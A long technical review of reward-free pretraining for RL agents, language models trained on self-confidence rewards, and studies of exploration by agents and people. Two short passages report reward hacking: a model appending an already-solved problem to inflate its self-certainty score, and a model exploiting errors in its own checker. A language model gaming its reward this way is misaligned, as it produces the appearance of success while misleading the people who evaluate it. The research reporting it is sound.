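*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) focuses on choosing which goals an agent should practise. One policy searches for hard goals, and another network predicts how often the agent would reach them. The system picks goals with a predicted failure rate between 10% and 90%, to avoid practice that is trivial or hopeless. The network predicts the failure rate after several episodes of adaptation, because the agent will also have several episodes to adapt to a new task. The agent remembers earlier episodes and their rewards, so it can improve at a task without any change to its network.

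Pappalardo tested the system, ULEE, in grid worlds of four or six rooms where the agent sees only nearby cells. Objects can interact under rules that change from task to task, and the agent isn't told the goal. On all three benchmarks, ULEE reached more than twice as many unfamiliar goals within 20 episodes as either random behaviour or an agent pretrained with DIAYN. Its average return rose up to threefold over 30 episodes. But on two of the benchmarks, it earned no reward on 60% of the tasks.

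The designer still had to define a goal. In one version, a goal was a count of each type of object in the grid. In the other, it was the exact layout of the grid, including the agent's position. The table gives average returns on four standard tasks that neither version had practised, after 20 episodes of adaptation:

| Task | Random behaviour | Goals as object counts | Goals as exact layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
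| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Cross an empty room, 8 × 8 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Cross an empty room, 16 × 16 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

The differences with doors are large, but those in the empty rooms are uncertain because results varied a lot between the four training runs. The agent learned to change things by practicing with object counts, but learned little about doors from practicing with layouts. The definition of a goal largely determined which later tasks the agent could learn, even though the designer had no particular task in mind in either case.

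### Where pretraining stands in 2026

The 2018 experiments showed that agents can learn recognisable behaviour without a task reward. They are now mainly of historical interest, and their methods serve as baselines. In 2026, researchers studied the more practical questions of which kind of pretraining helps most with a later task and how the agent should work out what that task is.

**Covering the environment.** An agent rewarded for novelty may visit every room during training and still end up with a policy that stays in one. Each room earns less reward as it becomes familiar, so the policy keeps shifting towards less familiar rooms. If a later task gives a reward only at a distant goal, the agent needs a policy that still goes everywhere.

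*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the final policy itself to spread its time across states. In a finite environment, its method, ROVER, minimises Σ d(s)², where d(s) is the discounted share of time the policy spends in state s. An agent that divides its time equally among four rooms scores 0.25, while one that spends 70% of it in one room and 10% in each of the others scores 0.52. The agent estimates these shares with a learned world model. When the model has no data about an action, it assigns the outcome to an imaginary "sink" state that carries a penalty. Without the sink, the objective counts missing data as coverage, and in one test the agent kept forgetting and rediscovering the same rooms.

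The researchers compared ROVER with five other methods in a U-shaped maze. The table shows the average percentage of the maze that each final policy covered in 50 runs:

| Method | Learning from images | Learning from position and speed |
|---|---|---|
| ROVER | 81 | 83 |
| Random actions | 76 | 76 |
| CIC (skill discovery) | 20 | 82 |
| APT with learned features (state entropy) | 65 | 65 |
| SMM (matching a target distribution) | 25 | 60 |
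| RND (curiosity) | 24 | 48 |
| MAXENT (state entropy) | 17 | 20 |

Random actions did better than every pretrained policy except ROVER and one version of CIC. ROVER's lead over random actions was only five to seven percentage points, and the random policy's result had a standard deviation of 12 points. The comparison also measures the quantity that ROVER was built to maximise. The other methods can still collect useful data during pretraining. In a separate test where new agents learned only from recorded data, ROVER's data were best with one learning algorithm, but CIC's were better with another when the goal was far away.

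In smaller mazes of connected rooms, ROVER also gave agents a faster start on later tasks than training from scratch. Pretraining took 10,800 steps in a maze with 153 states, or about 70 steps for each state that could later become a goal. That is few steps per task for someone who will set many tasks, but someone with only one goal still needs all 10,800. The designers also had to decide what the agent should cover. In the U-shaped maze, they counted positions and ignored speeds, which would be a poor choice if the later task were to move slowly.

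**Predicting features.** Many researchers now train behavioural foundation models, such as forward-backward representations, which can produce a policy for any task vector z. These models approximate a reward as φ(s) · z, where φ(s) is a list of learned features of the state, so they can represent only rewards that are weighted sums of those features.

*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple way of learning the features works about as well as more complicated ones. The method, RLDP, predicts the features of the next few states from the current features and the actions. On its own, this objective can be met perfectly by giving every state the same features. Training didn't go that far, but the features of different states did grow more alike, which narrows the range of rewards they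 can express. The researchers fixed this by adding a penalty that keeps the features varied.

They tested RLDP on recorded movements that an RND agent had collected, with four tasks for each of four simulated bodies. The scores below are averages over those tasks, on a scale where 1,000 is the maximum:

| Body | Untrained features | Forward-backward | Proto successor measure | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
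| Walker | 198 | 764 | 712 | 624 |
| Cheetah | 128 | 377 | 434 | 436 |
| Quadruped | 171 | 554 | 546 | 613 |
| Point mass | 183 | 610 | 629 | 671 |

All three learned methods do far better than untrained features, and their averages over all 16 tasks are close, between 576 and 586. No method is best on every task, and the choice can matter a lot for a particular one. On the task of making the walker flip, for example, forward-backward representations scored 977 and RLDP scored 493. RLDP had a clearer advantage when the recorded data covered little of the environment, beating the other methods on five of six tasks. Jajoo and colleagues attribute this to RLDP learning its features without estimating what would happen after actions missing from the data.

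**Inferring the task.** Once someone reveals a reward, the agent has to find the task vector z that matches it. The usual method, least squares, picks the z that minimises the average squared difference between φ(s) · z and the true reward over a set of recorded states. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that this can fit the reward poorly in the few states that matter most.

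A small example shows how. Suppose there is only one feature. It equals 1 in 98 ordinary states, each with a reward of 0.1, and −1 in two goal states, each with a reward of 1. Least squares gives

z = (98 × 0.1 − 2 × 1) / 100 = 0.078

The agent now estimates a reward of 0.078 in the ordinary states and −0.078 in the goal states, so it avoids the goal. Although this estimate is the best possible on average, it wrongly ranks the ordinary states above the goal states.

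Tu and colleagues' method, BLS, starts from the least-squares answer, then adjusts z to raise the estimated reward of high-reward states above that of other states, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. In the example, this pushes z towards negative values, which put the goal first. BLS improved results on 18 of 20 standard control tasks and 42 of 45 tasks with a simulated humanoid. With forward-backward representations, it raised the success rate in one medium-sized maze from 78% to 89%, but lowered it in one large maze from 52% to 46%.

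These gains came without any change to the pretrained model, so some of the poor performance that researchers might have blamed on pretraining came from how they told the agent what to do. BLS also needs two extra settings, a threshold for what counts as a high reward and a weight for the penalty. The best weight depends on whether most states carry some reward or only a few do.

### Revealing the task after training

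Most of these experiments share a design in which the agent trains without a task reward and then receives information about a task. The information takes several forms:

| Work | What designers chose before training | How the agent receives the task |
|---|---|---|
| Eysenbach and colleagues | What the classifier can see | A task reward picks, combines or fine-tunes skills |
| Warde-Farley and colleagues | How long the agent has to reach a goal | A goal image |
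| Pappalardo | What counts as a goal | Rewards during several episodes of practice |
| Pratticò and colleagues | What counts as coverage | Rewards during fine-tuning |
| Jajoo and colleagues; Tu and colleagues | The recorded data and the number of features | Rewards for a set of recorded states |

The design is a good test of whether people can specify the task later. It can't show that they never need to, because every agent in the table receives a reward or goal before it is scored. The high scores show that the agents had learned something useful for those tasks, but without the revealed reward or goal, nothing would have led the half cheetah to run forwards instead of backwards.

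A reward specified after training can also be just as wrong as one specified before it, and a more accurate zero-shot method will follow the wrong reward more closely. Suppose a cleaning robot has learned a perfect model of its room, and its owner then rewards it for the dust it picks up. With an accurate zero-shot method, the robot would immediately start tipping out its dust and vacuuming it up again.

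Specifying the reward after training has a practical advantage, because the owner can see the mistake and try the clean-floor reward without training the robot again. The practitioners described earlier wrote rewards by trial and error and needed a training run for each trial, whereas a behavioural foundation model would need only one short calculation. That could make it much easier to find a good reward, at least for tasks in which mistakes are visible and harmless. But none of these experiments tested whether people find good rewards more easily this way. The researchers used the rewards that came with the benchmarks and treated them as correct.

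Burda and colleagues' curiosity experiments come closer to testing whether agents can do without specification. In the games, their agents received no task information at any stage, and the researchers used the scores only to evaluate the agents. The agents often did well in games that people designed to reward exploration, but sometimes did worse than random play in others. This suggests that if an environment already favours the behaviour people want, an agent can behave that way without being told to.

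The usual design also assumes that someone can supply a reward for each of many recorded states before the agent acts. This is easy when the reward is a formula in a simulator, but much harder when it is a user's reaction or the future price of electricity. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) drops this assumption. Its agent starts with a pretrained model and no labelled data, and learns about the reward only by visiting states and observing what it receives.

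At each step, the agent estimates the task vector from the rewards so far. It then compares many possible task vectors and picks the one whose policy scores highest on expected return under that estimate plus a bonus for visiting states whose features it has little data on. If the features record which region of the grid the agent is in, its uncertainty about a region falls in proportion to the number of visits. The agent explores with the model's own policies, so it doesn't need a separate exploration method or further training.

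The researchers tested this in a 9 × 9 grid with nine features and noisy rewards. The agent could carry out the best policy after about 100 to 150 observations, compared with the 81 labels in a complete dataset of the grid. The additional observations require little extra computation in a simulator, but a person providing the feedback would have to judge the agent more than a hundred times in a very small world.

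The test also favoured the agent, because the researchers built every reward from the nine features the model already used. Bagot and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the features don't encode the reward. For example, if the features record only regions, the agent can't distinguish between cells in the same region. If the user cared about a single dirty cell, no amount of feedback would enable the agent to represent that request.

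## Language models trained on their own confidence

Unlike the agents in simulated worlds, which trained before they learned the task, a language model usually receives the task at the start, in its prompt. If the prompt is a mathematics problem, nobody has to explain what success means, but the training program still needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. In 2025, several research groups tried using the model's own confidence instead of a list of correct answers.

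A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to every token in its vocabulary. The usual reward for reasoning comes from a program that compares the model's final answer with an answer key or runs the model's code on a set of tests. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 solved 39% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning with such checks, solved 71%. However, someone has to write the answers and tests, and the hardest problems may have no known answer.

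### Two rewards that need no answer key

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) divides intrinsic rewards into two kinds. One measures the model's certainty within a single response, and the other measures agreement between several responses.

Self-certainty belongs to the first family. For a response of n tokens, it is

SC = (1/n) Σ KL[U ‖ pᵢ]

Here pᵢ is the model's probability distribution for the i-th token, given the question and the tokens before it, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary probability 1/V. The divergence at position i is the average of −log(V × pᵢ(j)) over all tokens j in the vocabulary.

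With a vocabulary of only four words, the values for a single position look like this:

| Probabilities of the four words | Self-certainty (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.62 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.99 |
| 0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 3.48 |

The last row has the highest score, although the model splits its probability almost evenly between two words. The formula averages over the whole vocabulary, so the score depends heavily on how small the smallest probabilities are. The score does not depend on which word the model then writes.

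Majority voting belongs to the second family. The model answers the same question N times, and each response y receives

r(y) = 1 if its final answer is the most common of the N, and 0 otherwise

If the model answers a question eight times and gives 12 four times, 15 three times and 20 once, the four responses ending in 12 each receive a reward of 1, even if 12 is wrong. The method needs final answers that a program can extract and compare, so it suits mathematics much better than essays.

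### Intuitor

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, a method that uses self-certainty as its only reward. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of problems from mathematics competitions. One round of training works as follows:

1. The model writes seven responses to each of 128 problems.
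2. The program calculates the self-certainty of each response.
3. Within each group of seven, it subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation. In a smaller group of three, scores of 20, 22 and 24 would become −1.22, 0 and 1.22.
4. It adjusts the model so that the tokens in above-average responses become more probable and those in below-average responses less probable. A limit on the size of each change and a penalty for moving away from the starting model keep the update small.

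The third step compares responses only with each other, so some of them get a positive score even if all seven are wrong.

Zhao and colleagues compared Intuitor with two versions of the same procedure, one using an answer key and the other using majority voting. The table gives the percentage of problems the 3-billion-parameter model solved. The model has to write programs in LiveCodeBench and predict a program's output in CRUXEval.

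| Training | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority voting | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, majority voting did about as well as the answer key, and Intuitor produced about three quarters of the improvement. Intuitor did better on code, even though the training contained only mathematics. Zhao and colleagues think one reason may be that the model had learned to write out its reasoning before writing the program.

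Intuitor's advantage in writing code mostly disappeared with other models. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 19.0% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 20.0% for training on the answer key. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the scores were 30.0% and 29.6%. With OLMo-2, a model from a different family, both methods scored 2.8%. On CRUXEval, Intuitor kept a lead of about four points with the two larger Qwen models, but not with OLMo-2.

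Some of the gains came from learning to respond in the right form. The smallest Qwen model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on school mathematics. Before training, it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so its first score is a poor measure of how much mathematics it knew.

Zhao and colleagues also found a clear case of specification gaming in an experiment where a fixed copy of the starting model calculated the self-certainty scores. After about 100 updates, the model in training began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current version of the model calculated the scores. But the main training runs lasted only 50 to 117 updates, too few to show whether the method stays stable.

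### Sharpening

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why such rewards can work at first and fail later. Their analysis starts from the standard objective for this kind of training, which is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL[π ‖ π₀]

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the policy at the start of the round, π₀, and β sets its weight. The objective can be rewritten as

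β log Z − β KL[π ‖ π*], where π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

and Z is the number that makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. Since Z doesn't depend on π, and a divergence is never below zero, the best policy is π* itself.

Under majority voting, the reward is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for all others. The update therefore multiplies the probability of every response with the most common answer by e^(1/β), leaves the others alone, and rescales. If the most common answer had a total probability of p, its new probability is

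p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In other words, the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of e^(1/β).

Suppose that β = 1, so the odds grow by a factor of 2.72 in each round. A model's most common answer to problem A appears in 40% of its responses and is right. Its most common answer to problem B also appears in 40% of its responses but is wrong, while 35% of its responses to B are right.

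| Idealised round | A: most common answer (right) | B: most common answer (wrong) | B: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 21% |
| 2 | 83% | 83% | 10% |
| 3 | 93% | 93% | 4% |

The most common answer gains exactly as much when it is wrong as when it is right. On problem B, the model gave the right answer about a third of the time before training and almost never afterward. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites research that found models losing correct answers in this way in practice, along with training collapse and the reinforcement of a model's existing preferences.

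He and colleagues call this process sharpening. They proved that if the most common answer never changes and every update makes some progress, its share approaches 100%. They also trained a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 responses per round so that chance would rarely affect the vote. On one problem, the share of the most common answer rose from 13% to 39% in ten updates and reached 99.8% after 50.

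The rounds in the table are idealised because each one runs until the model has fully optimised that round's rewards. Real training takes only one small step between votes. The value β = 1 is also much larger than usual. With β = 0.005, a value that Zhao and colleagues used, the multiplier is e²⁰⁰, and one idealised round would give the majority answer almost all the probability. In practice, the small steps slow sharpening more than the penalty does. When He and colleagues added a penalty of that size to training that had none, it delayed collapse by only about 40 updates.

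The argument applies less strictly to self-certainty, because a response can have high self-certainty without being the most probable one. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified policy that rewarding self-certainty lowers the entropy of the model's choices, making its output more predictable. The proof doesn't identify which answer the model will come to favor.

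### Longer training

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority voting and once with an answer key. On three sets of competition problems, majority voting at first matched or exceeded the answer key. As training continued, the responses increasingly agreed with each other, while accuracy fell.

The researchers then varied four training settings for five different rewards. The model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings combined, it collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the problems. It collapsed sooner when they collected more votes per problem. With 32 responses per problem it collapsed within 180 updates, and with 16 within 220, while with eight or fewer it lasted for a full pass. More votes make it easier to identify the model's most common answer reliably, but training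 then also pushes the model more strongly towards that answer.

The five rewards failed in three ways. In the table, yᵢ is the i-th token of the response and H[pᵢ] is the entropy of the model's distribution at that position.

| Reward | Formula | Result of long training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/n) Σ KL[U ‖ pᵢ] | Gradual decline |
| Majority voting | 1 for the most common answer, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |
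| Probability | p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × pₙ(yₙ) | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability | (1/n) Σ log pᵢ(yᵢ) | Repetition |
| Negative entropy | −(1/n) Σ H[pᵢ] | Repetition |

The formulas explain the last two patterns. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of ten tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.00003, so the probability reward favours answers with almost no reasoning. Averaging over tokens removes this bias but favours repetition, because a model that has started repeating a phrase can predict the next word almost perfectly, and each repetition raises the average. Zhao and colleagues saw the same thing when they tried negative entropy on their smallest model, which ended up repeating a single character whatever the prompt.

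To see what happens to individual answers, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Sharpening each answer separately can't explain the collapse, however. If the most common answer to every problem stayed the same, accuracy would settle at the share of problems on which the first majority was right. Accuracy fell below its starting level, so some majorities must have changed from right to wrong. He and colleagues suggest that updates from many different problems shift the whole model, while updates from a few affect little beyond those problems. In their tests, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 updates, and training on 512 or more led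 to collapse. They also chose 32 problems on which almost all the majority votes were wrong, and a model trained on them still improved on two separate sets of competition problems.

Training can also change a wrong majority answer to a right one. In another experiment, He and colleagues used majority voting to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 30 AIME 2024 problems they tested it on. Before training, the majority vote over 1,024 responses was right on 50.8% of the problems. After training, single responses were right 68.1% of the time. If training had only fixed each answer at the original majority, accuracy could not have risen much above 51%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's broader conclusion that intrinsic rewards amplify existing preferences and don't produce new knowledge. Becoming more consistent on some problems may also help the model reason about others, which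 could explain the result. In a small example of this, training on problems the model mostly got wrong corrected its answers to two problems outside the training set. But those two were unusually likely to benefit, because the model had also learned to answer them correctly in the single-problem runs.

### Better answers or better formatting

Zhang and colleagues found a much earlier decline. They trained three Qwen base models on the MATH problems with three confidence rewards, including self-certainty. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then fell, eventually below the starting level, but Qwen2.5-Math, which had extensive mathematical training, kept improving.

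They also checked where the early gains came from. The benchmark counts an answer only if the model puts it in a marked box, so a correct answer in the wrong format scores nothing. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on about 500 problems:

| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

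After 20 updates, the model's score had risen by 28 problems, but it was solving no more of them than before. The paper gives the last total as 235, but its counts add up to 261, so it seems to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers. The number of right answers falls either way. Zhao and colleagues reported 61% for this model on the same benchmark after 58 updates of Intuitor, compared with about 53% after 40 updates in this paper, so the results evidently depend heavily on the setup.

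Zhang and colleagues link the decline in accuracy to less frequent use of words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often mark a change of direction or a further step in the reasoning. In one model, the frequency of these words fell by more than a third over 80 updates. They argue that training first stops the model from rambling and then makes it settle on an answer too early. They did not test whether restoring these words would restore accuracy.

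They also found that models already fine-tuned to follow instructions gained little from confidence rewards. They attribute this to low entropy, meaning that the models' predictions were already fairly certain. He et al. doubt that entropy causes success or failure, because in their experiments base models started with higher entropy than fine-tuned ones but collapsed sooner. The two findings are compatible, because a base model may have both more formatting to learn and less reliable knowledge.

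### Selective feedback

Lu, Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the decline by using the model's confidence more cautiously in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (October 2026). They first ran Intuitor for longer. On Qwen3-1.7B, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between updates 30 and 80, while accuracy on validation problems fell from 73% to zero. In one case, the model had to list the divisors of 284. It worked out that 284/2 = 142 and checked its list several times, but left out 142. Its self-certainty on this problem was higher than earlier in training.

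Lu and colleagues suspected that the average was part of the trouble, because a few very confident passages can hide uncertain ones. Their method, SIF, compares responses in more detail:

1. For each response, it sorts the self-certainty scores of all the tokens from highest to lowest and takes the average in ten windows spread along this ranking.
2. It compares each pair of responses to the same question. A response wins the comparison if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows.
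3. A response that beats at least three quarters of the others receives a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. With eight responses, this means beating six of the other seven.
4. It leaves out responses that are too short to compare, and skips any question on which all the remaining responses have the same reward.

The table shows average accuracy on 12 sets of mathematics and science problems:

| Model | Before training | Intuitor | Majority voting | SIF | Answer key |
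|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 35.6 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

The SIF figures come from the end of training. For the other methods, Lu and colleagues used the version of the model that did best on the validation problems. This favours the other methods, and selecting that version requires correct answers. Someone running Intuitor without an answer key would not know when to stop training, and could end up with the version that gets everything wrong.

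SIF did better than training with the answer key on both Qwen models. But all the methods used the same settings for each model, and those settings may not have been the best for the answer key, so the result doesn't show that confidence contains more information than correct answers do.

SIF also slows the decline without stopping it. From the middle to the end of one training run, accuracy on the training problems fell from 75% to 71% with SIF, and from 69% to 25% with Intuitor. SIF still relies on the model's confidence, so it can favor a wrong response that is confident throughout. At the end of training, 27% of the responses that passed its filters were wrong. Lu and colleagues tested only small models and no programming tasks. Size may matter, because He and colleagues found that larger models collapsed sooner than smaller ones from the same family.

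He et al. found that, across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more from later training with an answer key. They propose choosing a model by a short run of this kind, which takes little compute and, they say, needs no correct answers. But measuring the collapse does require correct answers, because they define it as the point where less than 1% of the rewards agree with the correct ones.

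### Automatic checks

A model can also train without a human label for each answer if its reward depends on something other than its own confidence. He et al. distinguish two sources of such rewards. One is a procedure for checking solutions that are easier to check than to find. A computer can run a program's tests, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify in seconds a proof that might take a mathematician years to find. The other is ordinary text. A model can reason about how a passage continues and receive a reward if its prediction matches the next words, so any document can supply the correct answers.

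Unlike majority voting, these checks don't depend on the model's confidence. A compiler applies the same rules however confident the model becomes, and a false proof still fails even if the model has written it a thousand times. He et al. therefore expect rewards based on such checks to remain useful for longer as models improve.

Someone still has to decide what to check. In the number puzzle Countdown, a player must combine given numbers to reach a target. In one of their checks, He and colleagues required a valid expression, not an equation, that contained only the given numbers, used each exactly once and equalled the target. If they had checked only that the expression equalled the target, a model asked to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 could have written "24". Similarly, a proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to make sure that the statement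 expresses the question they meant to ask. With ordinary text, the reward favours whatever people wrote in the documents, and someone selects those documents.

In their Countdown experiment, He and colleagues had the model check its own solutions against the conditions, which worked much better than rewarding average log-probability. After about 200 updates, the model began to exploit its own checking mistakes. The accuracy of the rewards dropped, then recovered to just over 50% while the solutions kept improving. He and colleagues count this as an external reward because checking arithmetic is easier than solving the puzzle, but it is less independent than a compiler. One base model learned with only one of two wordings of the checking instructions, while its instruction-tuned version learned with both and went from over 60% accuracy to over 80%.

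### Knowledge from human text

Confidence can serve as a reward only because the model has already learned something. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Intuitor depends on the model having learned enough in earlier training. When they applied it to the base Llama-3.2-3B model, accuracy stayed close to zero, probably because that model had not learned to respond to chat prompts. He and colleagues found that Qwen models with specialised mathematical training or fine-tuning on worked examples stayed stable longer than the plain base model.

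Unlike a cleaning robot that starts with a table of zeros, a language model trained on its own confidence starts with knowledge that came largely from text people wrote, including many solved problems. Its reward contains no label for the current question, but the probabilities used to compute it reflect many earlier human judgements about what a good answer looks like. People also choose the questions and write the prompt. Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the prompt for their larger models, which otherwise solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one.

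The results show that a model can learn to apply information from its training text more consistently without anyone marking its answers. They give little reason to think that it could learn what people want if that information weren't already in the text. If many of the texts share a mistake, sharpening would make the model repeat it more reliably.

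## Observing agents and people who have no assigned task

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose a reward, trained an agent on it and looked at the result. In three other studies, researchers began by observing behaviour. In two of them, they recorded agents and people playing games, then calculated how much entropy, information gain and empowerment the play had produced. In the third, they left language-model agents on a simulated island without a task and described what the agents did.

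### Scoring recorded play

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, wanted to compare intrinsic objectives without training a new agent for each one. They recorded seven agents. One had trained on the game's points, two on a curiosity reward alone, and two on points and curiosity together. The sixth acted at random and the seventh did nothing. All seven played the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge for 100 million frames each, and five of them also played a version of Minecraft that gives points for collecting wood, making 26 pairings of agent and game.

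To count how often each situation came up, the researchers shrank every image to 8 × 8 grey pixels with four levels of brightness. They calculated the three objectives from these counts. For empowerment, they measured only what an agent used, rather than all that it had available. They also compared the images each agent saw with those in recordings of human players. The similarity score is the number of distinct images that both saw, divided by the number that at least one of them saw. If a person saw 100 distinct images and an agent saw 1,000, with 50 in common, the score would be 50/1,050, or about 5%.

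The table shows the correlations across all 26 pairings:

| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the images seen | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |

All three intrinsic objectives correlated more strongly with similarity to human behavior than with task reward. Two of them, entropy and information gain, also correlated more strongly with that similarity than task reward did. Matusch and colleagues therefore suggest that intrinsic objectives may be more useful than typical task rewards for designing agents that behave like people.

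The agent that did nothing accounts for much of this pattern. It came last or joint last on nearly every measure, and one point far below all the others can produce a strong correlation by itself. The paper lists the values for each agent, so it is possible to recalculate the correlations with human similarity without the idle agent:

| Game | Entropy, all seven agents | Entropy, idle agent left out | Task reward, all seven agents | Task reward, idle agent left out |
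|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Seaquest | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

In two of the games, entropy still correlates more strongly with human similarity than task reward does. In Montezuma's Revenge, entropy no longer correlates with human similarity, while task reward correlates with it almost perfectly, mainly because the agent with by far the most points also saw the most human-like images. Six agents per game are too few to settle which measure better matches human similarity. The published Minecraft similarities have only one significant digit, which is too coarse for the same calculation.

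Similarity was also low in absolute terms. The best agent scored 3.5% in Breakout and 1.2% in Montezuma's Revenge. The measure doesn't account for which actions the players took or the order in which they saw the images. Matusch and colleagues add that they don't know what instructions the human players received, so those players may have been trying to score points.

A high value on one of these objectives doesn't always reflect skilful exploration. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest entropy, probably because turning the camera at random produces many different images. It also had the highest empowerment in Breakout, where almost every action moves the paddle.

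### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) recorded people playing Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes. The participants saw a short video about the controls but were given no score or objective. Players can find food and water, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. Some of these achievements depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine coal.

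The analysis covers 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12. The researchers also trained 13 agents on each of three rewards: APT, which is based on entropy; NovelD, which is based on information gain; and a control that directly rewarded reaching achievements. Each agent trained for a million steps, while adults took about 2,700 actions on average and children about 1,300.

Adults scored higher than both kinds of curious agent on all five of the study's exploration measures, which covered achievements and how much of the map a player visited. Children did about as well as the NovelD agents and covered more of the map. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same study, reported that agents needed over 100 times as many interactions with the game as people did to reach similar performance.

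The people, however, already had some relevant knowledge. None had seen Crafter before, but 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft. That experience had little effect on their scores, but everyone also knew from ordinary life that people drink water and cut down trees. The researchers partly made up for this difference by giving the agents labels for the objects on screen instead of raw pixels. An agent could then tell a tree from a stone, but it still had to learn what each was good for.

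Adults who scored higher on entropy, information gain or empowerment also reached more achievements. Among children, this held for entropy and empowerment but not for information gain. The paper reports these relationships as fitted lines whose slopes differ significantly from zero, but gives no correlation coefficients. The result for information gain is the least secure, because Lidayan and colleagues found no significant relationship in adults either in their preprint.

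The study's measure of information gain may explain the difference between adults and children. The first time a player tries an action in a given situation, the total rises by log 2, or 0.69. The second attempt adds 0.41 and the tenth about 0.10, whether or not anything happens. A child who presses every button in front of a tree therefore scores high on information gain even if most of the buttons do nothing. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children may know less about which actions are likely to work.

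These correlations don't establish that people were trying to increase entropy or empowerment. Part of the relationship arises because the study includes the player's inventory in its definition of a state. Making a pickaxe changes the inventory, so the achievement itself creates a new state and tends to increase entropy. The empowerment score adds up the control a player has experienced over all states, so it also tends to grow as a player reaches more of them. Playing time may contribute too, because participants could stop early and both measures rose throughout play.

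The agents provide direct evidence that a high score on an objective doesn't show what produced the behaviour. Agents trained on achievements had about as much entropy and empowerment as the NovelD agents, although the achievement reward contained neither. The APT agents were trained on an entropy reward but had the lowest entropy of the three trained groups. The researchers think this is because APT measured entropy over everything the agent saw, including trivial differences in scenery, while the study measured it over things the player could directly affect.

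An observer who saw only these results might mistakenly conclude that the control agents were seeking entropy and the APT agents were not. Observers could make the same mistake with people, because an adult who wants a better pickaxe will pass through many new states and gain more control over the game while getting it. Lidayan and colleagues write that empowerment appeared to drive human performance, but they did not train an agent to maximise it because that would have required too much computation. A stronger test would be to change the game, for example by adding switches that control something useless, and check whether people spend time on them.

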